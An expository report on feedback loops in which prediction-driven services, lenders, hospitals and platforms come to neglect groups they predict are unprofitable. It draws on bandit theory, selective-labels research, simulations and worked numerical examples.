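# Feedback loops in which optimizing systems stop serving people they predict are unprofitable

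## How predicting a low payoff can lead to lasting neglect

Many organizations cannot serve everyone, so they start with the people they predict will bring the best return. A political campaign has a fixed number of canvassers, an employment office has a fixed number of training places, and a video platform has one screen per viewer to fill. An *optimizer* here is any system, automated or human-run, that chooses whom to serve so as to maximize a stated quantity, such as votes, job placements, minutes watched or profit. It chooses people by their *predicted payoff*, the estimated net gain from serving them, so those with a low predicted payoff get little or nothing.

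Passing over people with a low predicted payoff is often sensible, but repeating it can cause lasting neglect. Most of these systems choose again every week or month, and each round of choices affects the information behind the next predictions, and sometimes the people themselves. A low prediction can therefore persist after the evidence for it is out of date. Researchers call this circular process a feedback loop. When acting on a prediction changes what was predicted, they call it performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews 84 works in this young field.

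### The loop in five steps

The optimizer first scores everyone, using past data to estimate each person's payoff. It serves people in order from the highest score to the lowest until the budget runs out, and records outcomes only for the people it served. Then it retrains, re-estimating the payoffs with the new records added, and the cycle repeats. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes much the same sequence for a lender that scores every applicant, lends to those above a threshold, and sees repayment only from them.

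In an invented example, a service has 200 clients, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and can contact 100 of them a month. A contact costs 1 unit and a response is worth 5. Staff know from long experience that people in A respond 30% of the time, so contacting one yields an average net payoff of 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 units. Group B is new, and nobody at the service knows that its true response rate is 40%, which would make the average net payoff 1 unit. Staff tried 10 people from B and 2 responded, so the service estimates B's response rate at 20% and predicts a net payoff of 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0 units per contact.

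Everyone in A now ranks above everyone in B. The service contacts all of A each month and earns 50 units, half of what it would have earned by contacting B. The people in B go without something they would have taken up more readily than people in A do. The service's records don't show this, because each month adds 100 outcomes from A and none from B. The estimate for A grows more precise, while the estimate for B stays at 20%.

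Ordinary bad luck is enough to cause this. With a true rate of 40%, a sample of 10 people yields two responses or fewer about 17% of the time. An overestimate would have done no lasting damage. If 6 of the 10 had responded, the service would have contacted all of B the next month, found a rate near 40%, and corrected its estimate.

### Three kinds of exclusion

The example shows an *untested error*, a prediction that is wrongly low and persists because the optimizer never serves the people it excludes and so never observes them. Two small changes to the example produce the other two kinds of exclusion, a *self-fulfilling prediction* and a *misaimed objective*. This three-way division is original to this report, and it is useful because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

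The error goes untested because of a data problem called *selective labels*. A label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when they exist only for people whom someone served or approved. For example, a bank sees repayment only on loans it made, and a court learns whether a defendant would offend before trial only if the judge released the defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians had been working on a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. Verification bias can make a diagnostic test look better or worse than it is when only some patients get the definitive examination. Selective labels also make it harder to judge a replacement system. As D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans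 make the decisions*, the data for the comparison come from the decision system that the replacement is supposed to improve on.

More retraining does not necessarily help. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example that can be read as lending. Every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a feature that the current model scores below the threshold. The lender sees outcomes only for the remaining tenth, all of whom repay. Retraining on those records pushes the model as far as it can go toward the rule that rejected the majority, whereas a model trained on everyone's outcomes would give the feature no weight. No applicant changes their behavior in this example, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

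Now suppose that neglect does change people. Let B's response rate fall by a tenth each month that the service ignores the group, perhaps because its members forget that the service exists or make other arrangements. The rate falls from 40% to 36%, then 32.4%, then 29.2%, so after three months B really is a worse prospect than A. After seven months the rate is about 19%, just under the 20% that the service wrongly assumed at the start. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, a low prediction that becomes true because acting on it worsens the outcome. Fresh sampling would have exposed the error at the start, but an auditor who contacted a new sample from B in the eighth month would find the estimate about right and might well approve the model.

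A *misaimed objective* can cause neglect even when the predictions are correct. Suppose the service is an emergency rent fund that knows B's true response rate is 20%, and a contact in B earns nothing on its books. A response from B keeps a family housed, while a response from A saves somebody a late fee, but the books value both at 5. If the fund valued a response from B at more than 7.5, B would come first. More data won't change the ranking, because the estimates are already correct. The problem is that the predicted quantity doesn't measure what the service is for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of health programs that rank patients by predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need.

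### Level and difference

Systems often optimize the level of a person's outcome when they should optimize *uplift*, the difference that being served makes to that outcome. Suppose that 28 of the 30 people who respond in group A would have come forward without any contact, and that nobody in B would have. Contacting A then gains 2 responses, while contacting B gains 20, even at a 20% response rate. A service that ranks groups by response rate would spend its whole budget on A, where contact makes little difference. Uplift is harder to measure than response because the service can't see what the same person would do both with and without contact. It has to compare similar people instead, ideally after assigning the contacts at random.

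Reversing the ranking to serve the people with the worst prospects first can work very poorly. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, examined that policy with data from two randomized trials at the City University of New York, which together covered over 53,000 students. The university sent a random group of students extra texts and emails about renewing their federal financial aid, while the rest got only the usual emails from their college. In the 2017 trial, the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. They then estimated the effect of reminding only some of the students, chosen by various rules. Starting with the students least likely to file did very poorly, while starting with the most likely did quite well. The best rule took students with middling chances first and those with low chances last, and by reminding half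 of the students it achieved around 75% of the gain from reminding everyone.

In this case, the service helped the people with the lowest predictions the least, but I would not generalize very far from that.

A text message is a weak intervention, and it probably works best on students who are already close to acting. The trials don't show whether something stronger, such as an hour with an adviser, would have worked for the others.

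There are also arguments for using plain response scores. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) points out that when fewer than 1% of consumers buy a product, even the top-scoring people may have only a 10% chance of buying, so an advertiser wastes little on people who are certain to buy anyway. It adds that people interested in a product are probably also more open to advertisements for it. Liu and colleagues accept that an agency may have good moral reasons to put need ahead of uplift and serve the most vulnerable first, even if others would gain more. But they want the agency to make that choice openly, because a ranking formula can otherwise determine who comes first without anyone having discussed it.

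### Five places where a decision feeds back

The three kinds of exclusion describe what goes wrong for the people left out, but an engineer will also want to know where the decision feeds back into the system. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 papers on the subject and found that five such places accounted for every example.

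| Place | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up at all | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who give up on it, and later training data come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | What a person is actually like | A news recommender shifts a reader's opinion through the articles it shows |
| Features | What the data show about a person | A borrower repays a loan and gains a better credit score |
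| Model data | Whose outcomes enter the training data | An employer finds out how well people work only if it hired them |
| Outcome | The result itself | A lender charges a risky-looking borrower more, and the higher rate makes default likelier |

Several of these loops can operate at once, and lending can involve all five. The model-data loop alone can leave an error untested. A prediction can become self-fulfilling through the person, the features or the outcome. The sampling loop can contribute to both problems, because people who stop applying no longer supply data and cannot be served. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) uses the term "suppressing" for one version of this, in which past exclusion drives people away from an opportunity and an algorithm may then learn to hide it from them. A misaimed objective can exclude someone without any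 loop, since a single round of ranking by the wrong quantity is enough.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and a single item to recommend. In the sampling version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The group with less initial interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. Because the simulation makes the drastic assumption that everyone without a recommendation leaves, this figure illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast for any real platform. The model-data version is closer to the 200-person example. Predictions for the more interested group soon became accurate, while those for the other group stayed poor for much longer. They improved only because random noise lifted a few of its members over the threshold, which gave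 the platform data about them.

### When low service is right, and when a loop helps

A low prediction can still be correct. If B truly responded at 10%, had no special need and did not change when ignored, each contact with the group would lose half a unit on average, and the service would be right to leave it alone.

A real example is WISDOM, a breast cancer screening study that compared annual mammograms with schedules based on each woman's estimated risk (Fernandez, 2025, *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*). Its first phase enrolled 46,000 American women. Women in their forties with the lowest risk had no screening until their risk rose or they turned 50. Among the 28,372 women assigned at random, the risk-based approach did no worse than annual screening on cancers of stage IIB or above. That comparison includes high-risk women who got more attention, so it is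 only indirect evidence about the women who got less. Unlike group B's exclusion, theirs had an end date and a condition for lifting it sooner.

Feedback can also correct a mistake. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform began by underrating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accurate new information kept updating the users' features, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. Hospitals create helpful feedback loops on purpose. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will soon be back in the hospital, so that staff can follow up and prevent it. They contrast these with models that predict death, where a poor prognosis may lead doctors to withdraw treatment that could have kept the patient alive.

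## Why a wrong prediction survives when the people it excludes are never observed

In the 200-person example, one unlucky sample was enough to keep group B out. Statisticians work out how likely such a mistake is and how long it can last using a simple model called a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine.

A two-armed bandit offers two options, called arms, each with a fixed chance of success that the player doesn't know. In every round the player picks one arm and sees whether it succeeds, but doesn't learn whether the other arm would have succeeded. In the example, the arms are the two groups, and picking an arm means contacting somebody from that group.

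The service follows a *greedy rule*, which always picks the option with the best current estimate and never tries another just to learn. The alternative is *exploration*, which means serving some people despite a low or uncertain prediction to learn the true payoff. Exploration loses money because many low predictions are correct, and most of the benefit goes to people who come later.

### How a greedy rule abandons the better option

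In the textbook case, a greedy rule tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average reward. If the better arm fails its one trial and the worse arm succeeds, the rule picks the worse arm forever, because the worse arm's average can never fall to zero, where the better arm's average remains.

Even with a larger initial sample, the rule goes wrong if the better arm happens to look worse than the alternative. In the 200-person example, the chance of that was 17%. The risk would be much smaller if the rule went wrong only when every initial trial of the better arm failed. For an arm with a 40% success rate, the chance would then be 0.6% after 10 trials and less than 1 in 10 billion trillion after 100.

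Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved a general result about this risk. Let each arm have N initial trials, and let Δ be the gap between the two true success rates. The chance that the greedy rule never returns to the better arm is at least

(a / √N) × e^(−b × N × Δ²),

where a and b are constants that depend only on how far the two rates are from 0% and 100%. When the gap is smaller than about 1/√N, the exponential factor hardly matters and the bound is roughly proportional to 1/√N. It then shrinks slowly, and four times as much initial data only halves it. When the gap is larger, the bound does fall exponentially, because a big sample makes the better arm obvious.

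In the example, if B's true rate is 40%, the chance that its initial sample comes out below A's 30% drops from 17% with 10 trials to about 1.5% with 100 and less than 1 in 50,000 with 400. If B's true rate is 33%, the chance is still about 23% with 100 trials and 9% with 400, though the mistake is also smaller, because it loses 3 responses per 100 contacts instead of 10. A decent pilot study therefore protects a group that is much better than the alternative, but it may well miss one that is slightly better.

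The proof considers the case where, by chance, the better arm's average after its initial trials falls below some threshold and the worse arm's average stays above a slightly higher threshold however long the rule keeps picking it. The greedy rule then never picks the better arm again, because that arm's average can't change until the rule picks it. The two arms' results are independent, so the probability that both events happen is the product of their probabilities.

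An average of N trials often misses the true rate by about 1/√N, so the bad luck is fairly likely if the gap is no bigger than that. The good luck, a running average that never dips below a threshold, is rarer. Its chance is at least proportional to the distance between the threshold and the true rate, which is about 1/√N in the proof. In the 200-person example, the service already knows A's rate from long experience, so B's bad luck is enough by itself.

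Once the rule is stuck, it loses Δ in every round. *Regret* is the total shortfall compared with always picking the best arm. A greedy rule's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With good bandit algorithms, it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

Banihashem and colleagues also prove a version with no initial trials, in which decision-makers start from beliefs. Suppose decision-makers expect A to beat B by 10 percentage points, and the two actual rates come from the distribution they assume. Then there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries B.

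Results from A raise or lower its expected lead over B, but the average of that lead across all possible futures stays at 10 points. Nobody tries B until the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the futures in which someone tries B contribute zero or less to the average. The futures in which nobody tries B must therefore contribute at least 10 points. Since the lead can't exceed 100 points, those futures must have a probability of at least 10%.

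In some of those futures B really is worse, so ignoring it does no harm. But if the beliefs give every combination of rates some minimum weight, there is also a positive chance that B is clearly better and nobody finds out.

### Margins of error and a few optimists

A natural safeguard is to rank unfamiliar groups by the top of a confidence interval instead of the average. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, a chooser may value an arm (an option) at anything within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of trials so far and η sets the width of the interval. If η is fixed, the chance of permanent failure never drops to zero. Once an arm is no longer chosen, its n stops growing and the top of its interval stays fixed. If that top is below the other arm's true rate, the arm never gets another trial.

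Wider intervals still help. For choosers who always use the top of the interval, the chance of failure falls exponentially as η rises. In the 200-person example, a 90% interval (η of about 1.5) around 2 responses in 10 has a top of roughly 59%, well above A's 30%, so the service would try B again. But any constant η leaves some chance of lasting exclusion. To stop regret from growing in proportion to time, η has to increase with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does in a standard algorithm called UCB1.

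A lender that marks down applicants it knows little about is in effect using the bottom of the confidence interval. Banihashem and colleagues find that, given enough initial data for the size of the markdown, this caution, however strong, leaves the lower bound on the probability of failure the same as under the plain greedy rule.

Only some decisions need to be optimistic. Suppose each decision has a 10% chance of coming from an optimist, who uses the top of a wide interval. The optimists keep trying the better arm until it has a solid record, and then even pessimists soon stop preferring the worse one. If the chance is 5% instead, the loss during the learning phase about doubles. The authors conclude that a "small fraction of optimists goes a long way", although a small loss per round remains unless the optimism grows over time.

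This suggests that a few caseworkers in an employment office could correct everyone's estimates by taking chances on unfamiliar clients. The others would have to see the results, because in the model every chooser has the full record of earlier decisions.

Caseworkers also each make more than one decision, so they have some reason to experiment for their own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, examined whether that is enough. Each participant in their model makes a short run of decisions, plans them as well as possible given everything that came before, and incurs a small penalty for each try. For any fixed length of run, the participants still have a positive chance of collectively giving up on the better arm, and expected regret still grows in proportion to time. Someone with few decisions left gains little from a try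 that helps only through later decisions.

### When results carry over between options

So far, results from one arm have given no information about the other, but many real problems have structure that links the arms. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy rule succeeds for any known structure with finitely many possibilities.

Under their test, a problem is *self-identifiable* if, for every inferior option, knowing its exact payoff and the problem's structure would be enough to prove it inferior. The greedy rule's regret then grows only logarithmically. For instance, if the service knew that the response rates of A and B add up to 70%, it could learn about B by contacting A. An observed rate of 30% in A would imply 40% in B, and the service would switch to B.

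If the problem fails the test, there is at least one *decoy*, a wrong description of the world that is exactly right about the option in use and makes that option the best one. In the 200-person example, "A responds at 30% and B at 20%" is a decoy, and it fits every result the service will ever get from A. Slivkins and colleagues prove that whenever a decoy exists, a greedy rule that starts with one trial of each option has a positive chance of getting stuck with the decoy forever.

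The probability of lasting failure that their theorem guarantees can be tiny, so the theorem shows that such failure is possible but not how common it is. But decoys exist for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where similar options have similar payoffs.

### When a greedy rule is good enough

A wrong prediction is much more likely to be corrected if people differ in many ways and the optimizer can tailor its choices to them. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers a choice between two options, such as two treatments, for each person in a stream. Each option's payoff is a weighted sum of the person's features, with unknown weights, plus noise. A greedy doctor gives each patient the treatment that looks better for that patient. Even a treatment that the doctor underrates will look better for some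 patients, so the doctor keeps getting evidence on both treatments, which corrects the estimates.

The proof needs a condition called *covariate diversity*. Picture each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and cut the space in two with any flat boundary through the origin. The people on each side must still vary enough in every direction. If X is the list of a person's features and u is the direction that sets the boundary, the condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

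E[X Xᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least some positive number, whatever u is. The indicator 1{…} keeps only the people on one side, and the smallest eigenvalue measures the spread in the direction where they vary least. Under this condition each treatment goes to at least a fixed share of patients, and regret grows with the logarithm of time, which no algorithm can improve on except by a constant factor. With more than two options, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee success only with some probability.

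*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. An adversary chooses people's features, and a little random noise is then added to them. The noise is enough to make the greedy rule's average loss shrink over time, although the guarantee weakens as the noise gets smaller. If each option has its own weights, the analysis also relies on an initial batch of data on every option, called a warm start. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) finds that with this kind of random variation, the greedy rule almost matches the best possible rate of learning.

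Bastani and colleagues also cite a test by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues describe the results of large experiments as mixed, with some confirming the need for exploration. Still, results like the greedy rule's are a reason not to insist on exploration everywhere. A hospital whose patients vary along many continuous measurements may learn what it needs by treating each one as well as it can.

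The diversity condition fails when a group is isolated. Suppose a lender's model includes a feature that equals 1 for members of a certain group and 0 for everyone else. If the feature has a large enough negative weight, the model rejects every member, however much they differ in income, age and everything else. The feature is then 0 for every approved borrower, so no amount of repayment data from them can reveal that the weight is wrong.

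Slivkins and colleagues prove a formal version of this for choices among several options. If one option's payoff depends on a weight that affects no other option, under some further conditions a decoy exists that makes that option look worthless. The greedy rule can then avoid that option forever, however much data it collects on the others.

### How groups drop out of the data

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies this problem in systems that approve or reject people and retrain on the results. It calls a group *censored* if every version of the model rejects people with the group's features, so their outcomes never enter the data. The model may be right about them, but a lender's records would look the same whether they would have defaulted or repaid.

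The paper describes four ways a group can become censored. One is *sample selection bias*, in which the initial data don't represent the people the system will judge. The paper's example is redlining, the historical practice in which US lenders refused loans in certain neighborhoods, often those near predominantly Black ones. Lenders recorded no repayments from the people they refused, and a model trained on the remaining data can repeat the refusals.

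*Uneven data quality* can exclude a group whose members are good prospects. In one of the paper's examples, 70 of 100 applicants in a group have a good outcome, but recording errors turn 40% of those outcomes into bad ones, leaving only 42 good outcomes in the data. A model that approves anyone with a better than even chance of a good outcome would reject these applicants, though it would accept them if the data were correct.

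*Operational changes* are changes to the approval rule. A lender might require a higher predicted chance of repayment during a recession, and some groups would then drop out of the data. In the paper's simulation, a single adjustment to the first model shut a group out for the whole run, even though the system kept retraining.

In a *distribution shift*, the features or their relation to the outcome change. Suppose a loan application used to include verified home ownership, and the lender makes that question optional. Some homeowners will skip it, look riskier than they are, and get turned down.

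### What the simulations found

Chien and colleagues measured the damage by simulating lenders over 12 periods. Each period brought 100 new applicants, of whom 15% on average belonged to the group at risk. The lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to all the outcomes it had collected, approved everyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50%, and added the new outcomes to its data. The researchers induced censoring by removing every successful member of the group from the initial data, so the first model's data on the group contained only failures. They ran eight versions of the simulation, ten times each.

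In the main version, group membership raises the chance of repayment. The lender approved 58.6% of the group's applicants when its initial data was complete. When the group's successes were missing from that data, it approved 0%, even after twelve rounds of retraining. The lender also made about 1.3 times as many good loans with complete initial data than it did with the successes missing, and no more bad ones.

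The usual measure of accuracy, *AUC*, did not reveal the error. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The censored lender's AUC was 0.795 on its own records but 0.671 on a representative sample of applicants. The lender with complete initial data scored 0.779 on its own records and 0.777 on the representative sample. Judged by their own records, the lender that rejected the entire group therefore looked more accurate.

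The researchers then tried several remedies. One approved a random 1% of the applicants whom the model rejected. Another also approved 1%, but favored those with the lowest predicted chances. A third was *recourse*, which means telling rejected applicants which feasible changes would get them accepted. The researchers assumed in their simulation that everybody made the changes and reapplied.

| Policy | Group approval, main version | Group approval, range over eight versions | True AUC, main version |
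|---|---|---|---|
| Censored, no remedy | 0.0% | 0.0–2.7% | 0.671 |
| Complete initial data | 58.6% | 33.5–65.5% | 0.777 |
| Random approval | 14.6% | 12.1–27.1% | 0.738 |
| Random approval favoring low scores | 21.3% | 1.2–24.5% | 0.744 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 8.4–47.3% | 0.727 |
| Recourse plus random approval | 53.0% | 15.7–54.3% | 0.738 |

According to the paper's text, the group's approval rate without censoring was above 58% in all eight versions, but the paper's table lists lower rates for four of them. The remedies are also a little more effective than their percentages indicate, because rejected applicants reapply under those policies and are counted again each time, which lowers the approval rate.

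Random approval always got some of the group approved. In the main version, it raised the numbers of good and bad loans by about a fifth each. Favoring the lowest scores worked better in that version, where the model badly underrated the group. In two other versions, favoring the lowest scores got only 1.2% of the group approved, against about 12% for plain random approval. A lender that doesn't know which group it is missing can't tell beforehand which kind of randomness it needs.

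Random approval can also be very slow when the missing group is small. In the paper's example, the group makes up 1% of rejected applicants, and the lender approves 1% of rejections at random. If the lender rejects 100 people each period, it would wait 100 periods on average for one outcome from the group, and it would need many more outcomes to change the model.

Recourse beat both kinds of random approval in six of the eight versions. In the main version, people who reapplied and were eventually approved also needed fewer reapplications with recourse, an average of 1.21 compared with 3.59 under random approval. The changes people made in that version raised their true chance of repaying by an average of 21.7 percentage points.

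That benefit depends on the model using features that cause repayment. In a version where the features don't cause repayment, the same kind of advice raised the true chance of repayment by only 3.2 points. In the most complex version, which has features such as income and savings, following the advice lowered that chance by 32 points. Applicants in that version changed whatever the model rewarded, and some of those changes made them less likely to repay.

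Recourse can also fail for simpler reasons. In the main version, 20.3% of the applicants who followed the advice were still rejected because retraining had changed the model. Sometimes no feasible change is large enough. When the researchers limited how far applicants could raise one feature, the group stayed censored for all 12 periods. Adding random approval covers some of these cases, and combining it with recourse produced the highest approval rate for the group in seven of the eight versions.

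In these simulations, the researchers removed the group's successes on purpose and knew exactly whom to look for. An auditor would need outcomes from outside real lenders' own records to measure how often a group of good borrowers disappears from the data.

### Borrowers with thin credit files

People with thin credit files, which contain few entries or none, are the best-known real candidates for this kind of exclusion. Lenders predict repayment mainly from past borrowing. Someone who has never borrowed gets a low score, is likely to be turned down, and so can't build the record that would raise the score. Chien and colleagues put the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million, an often-quoted count of "credit invisibles" that goes back to a 2015 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau has since corrected that count, so it is not a reliable current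 figure.

A lender can shut out people with thin credit files even if it has no bias against them and its average prediction for them is correct. Suppose it approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and half of the thin-file applicants have a 95% chance while the other half have a 75% chance. With good information, the lender would approve the safer half, but if it can't tell the applicants apart, it gives them all the average, 85%, and rejects everyone. If the average were above 90%, poor information would help the group, because the lender would approve everyone.

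Chien and colleagues, citing Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson among others, note that lenders' data, such as credit histories, are noisier for historically marginalized groups. If so, the same approval bar will treat equally reliable people differently depending on how well the data describe them. Lowering the bar for everyone would let in some of the safer borrowers with little credit history, but it wouldn't distinguish them from the riskier ones. Someone has to lend to these borrowers and record whether they repay to learn which are which.

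Unlike the service that ignored group B, lenders share some of their results through credit bureaus, which pool repayment records. One lender that lends to someone with little credit history can create a record that other lenders will see, much as a few optimists can in the bandit model. The borrower stays shut out only if nearly every lender relies on similar data and has similar approval standards.

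## How neglect can make a prediction come true

Trial loans can show that an untested prediction is wrong, but they come too late once neglect has made the prediction true. The 200-person example assumed that group B's response rate would fall while the service ignored the group. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this might happen. Patients can lose a treatment that was helping them, users can give up on a service that works badly for them, and workers can decide not to train for jobs they don't expect to get. Voters whom no campaign contacts and video creators whom nobody watches may react similarly. Mathematical proofs show that these declines can happen under stated assumptions, but evidence that they do happen is scarcer, and much of it comes from simulations and laboratory experiments.

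### Patients who lose a treatment that works

Doctors sometimes reserve a harsh or scarce treatment for the patients with the best prognosis. An accurate survival model can then harm patients while its accuracy appears to improve, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

The main example is hypothetical but uses realistic medical assumptions. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. Because the side effects are severe, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a low chance of survival and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better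 to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. In the example, the hospital ends up withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would help and giving it to patients who get no benefit.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's AUC. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumors, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC (counting ties as half) is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of non-survivors with the lower score.

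| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow tumors get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors with the higher score | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of deaths with the lower score | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy 20 more people die, and the AUC goes up because the two groups now differ more.

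Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and that it now treats only patients whose score is above a threshold. They also assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that no outcome is certain. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUC stays the same or rises when the hospital reserves treatment for patients with a good prognosis. The policy does harm whenever it takes the treatment away from a group that was benefiting from it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past records.

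A rising AUC can also be good news. Under the same assumptions, its meaning depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
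| No one | Patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

For instance, a clinic might start giving a heart drug to the patients a model rates as high-risk. If the drug works, it prevents some of the heart attacks that the model predicted, so the model's AUC falls. A clinic that judged the model by its AUC might then stop using it, even though it was helping to save lives.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more revealing. In the cancer example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, but only 20% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated on the old records stays well calibrated only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. But a hospital might respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The new version would predict 20% survival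 for these patients, which matches the recent records, and they would still not get radiotherapy.

Harmful cases occurred in the paper's simulations across a range of ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real hospitals. The closest real example in the paper is small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. That may well be right for many of these patients. According to the paper, the best test is a trial that gives a random selection of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

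### Users who give up on a service

People can also leave of their own accord, like the non-native speakers who give up on a voice assistant. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with a retention equation. The expected number of users from group k in the next round is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the group's current number of users, Rₖ(t) is its average loss (a measure of how badly the service works for it), and bₖ is the number of new users per round. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. After each round, the service retrains on the remaining users, choosing the model with the lowest average loss.

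In the simplest version, the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, so a group with a constant error rate settles at bₖ, the number of newcomers per round, divided by that rate. If two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a round and the service makes errors for 20% of users in both, each group settles at 5,000 users and overall accuracy is 80%. If the error rate then falls to 5% for one group and rises to 50% for the other, the first group grows to 20,000 users and the second shrinks to 2,000. Overall accuracy rises to 91%, even though accuracy for the second group has fallen to 50%. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that a shrinking minority counts for less and less in the overall figure, so that figure can improve while the minority's service gets worse.

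A simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues shows how a service that starts by treating two groups equally can end up neglecting one. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and the service sorts users into two classes by drawing a straight line between them. One line works well for both groups. Each group also has its own ideal line, which does no better than chance on the other group. At first the service finds the shared line. Then random fluctuations leave one group slightly smaller, so the retrained line tilts toward the larger group's ideal line, and more of the smaller group's members leave. On most runs, the smaller group's accuracy falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from that group, because its newcomers still arrive but are a tiny share of all users.

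The paper also proves when an equal start is unstable, meaning that any small imbalance will grow. This depends on two factors, how much a slight change in the mix of users alters each group's loss and how strongly user numbers respond to loss. Suppose a service must give everyone the same number, but half its users want −1 and the other half want 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want, and a share e^(−loss) of users stay. An answer of 0 gives both groups the same loss, but this balance is unstable because the first factor is 4, and stability would require it to be no more than about 3.4. One extra user on either side is enough to start a drift, which continues until the service gives one group exactly what it wants.

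### Protecting the worst-off group without knowing who is in it

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimizing a worst-case loss instead of the average. The service scores each model by its average loss when users are reweighted in the least favorable way, within a limit, and picks the model with the lowest score. To protect every group that makes up at least a share α of users, the limit lets the reweighted mix differ from the real one by up to (1/α − 1)², as measured by chi-squared divergence. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the average loss of any such group, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss for each of them, even if the service doesn't know who belongs to which group.

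In training, this means ignoring users whose loss is below a cutoff and, for the rest, minimizing the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds it. With a cutoff of 1, a user with a loss of 2 counts as 1, and a user with a loss of 4 counts as 9. Training therefore focuses heavily on the model's worst failures. If every group's loss stays low enough in each round, no group falls below the minimum share. According to the paper, this condition is hard to check in practice.

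In the simulation with two groups, the method kept accuracy at about 80% throughout. Even when the minority made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy was 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method on people, using an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and others in Standard American English. They trained ten versions, using average or worst-case loss and five mixes of tweets. A thousand paid participants each used one version to copy ten tweets, rated it, and said whether they would keep using it. For people copying the tweets in African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the other group. Participants' comments suggested that they cared more about help with slang than with common words.

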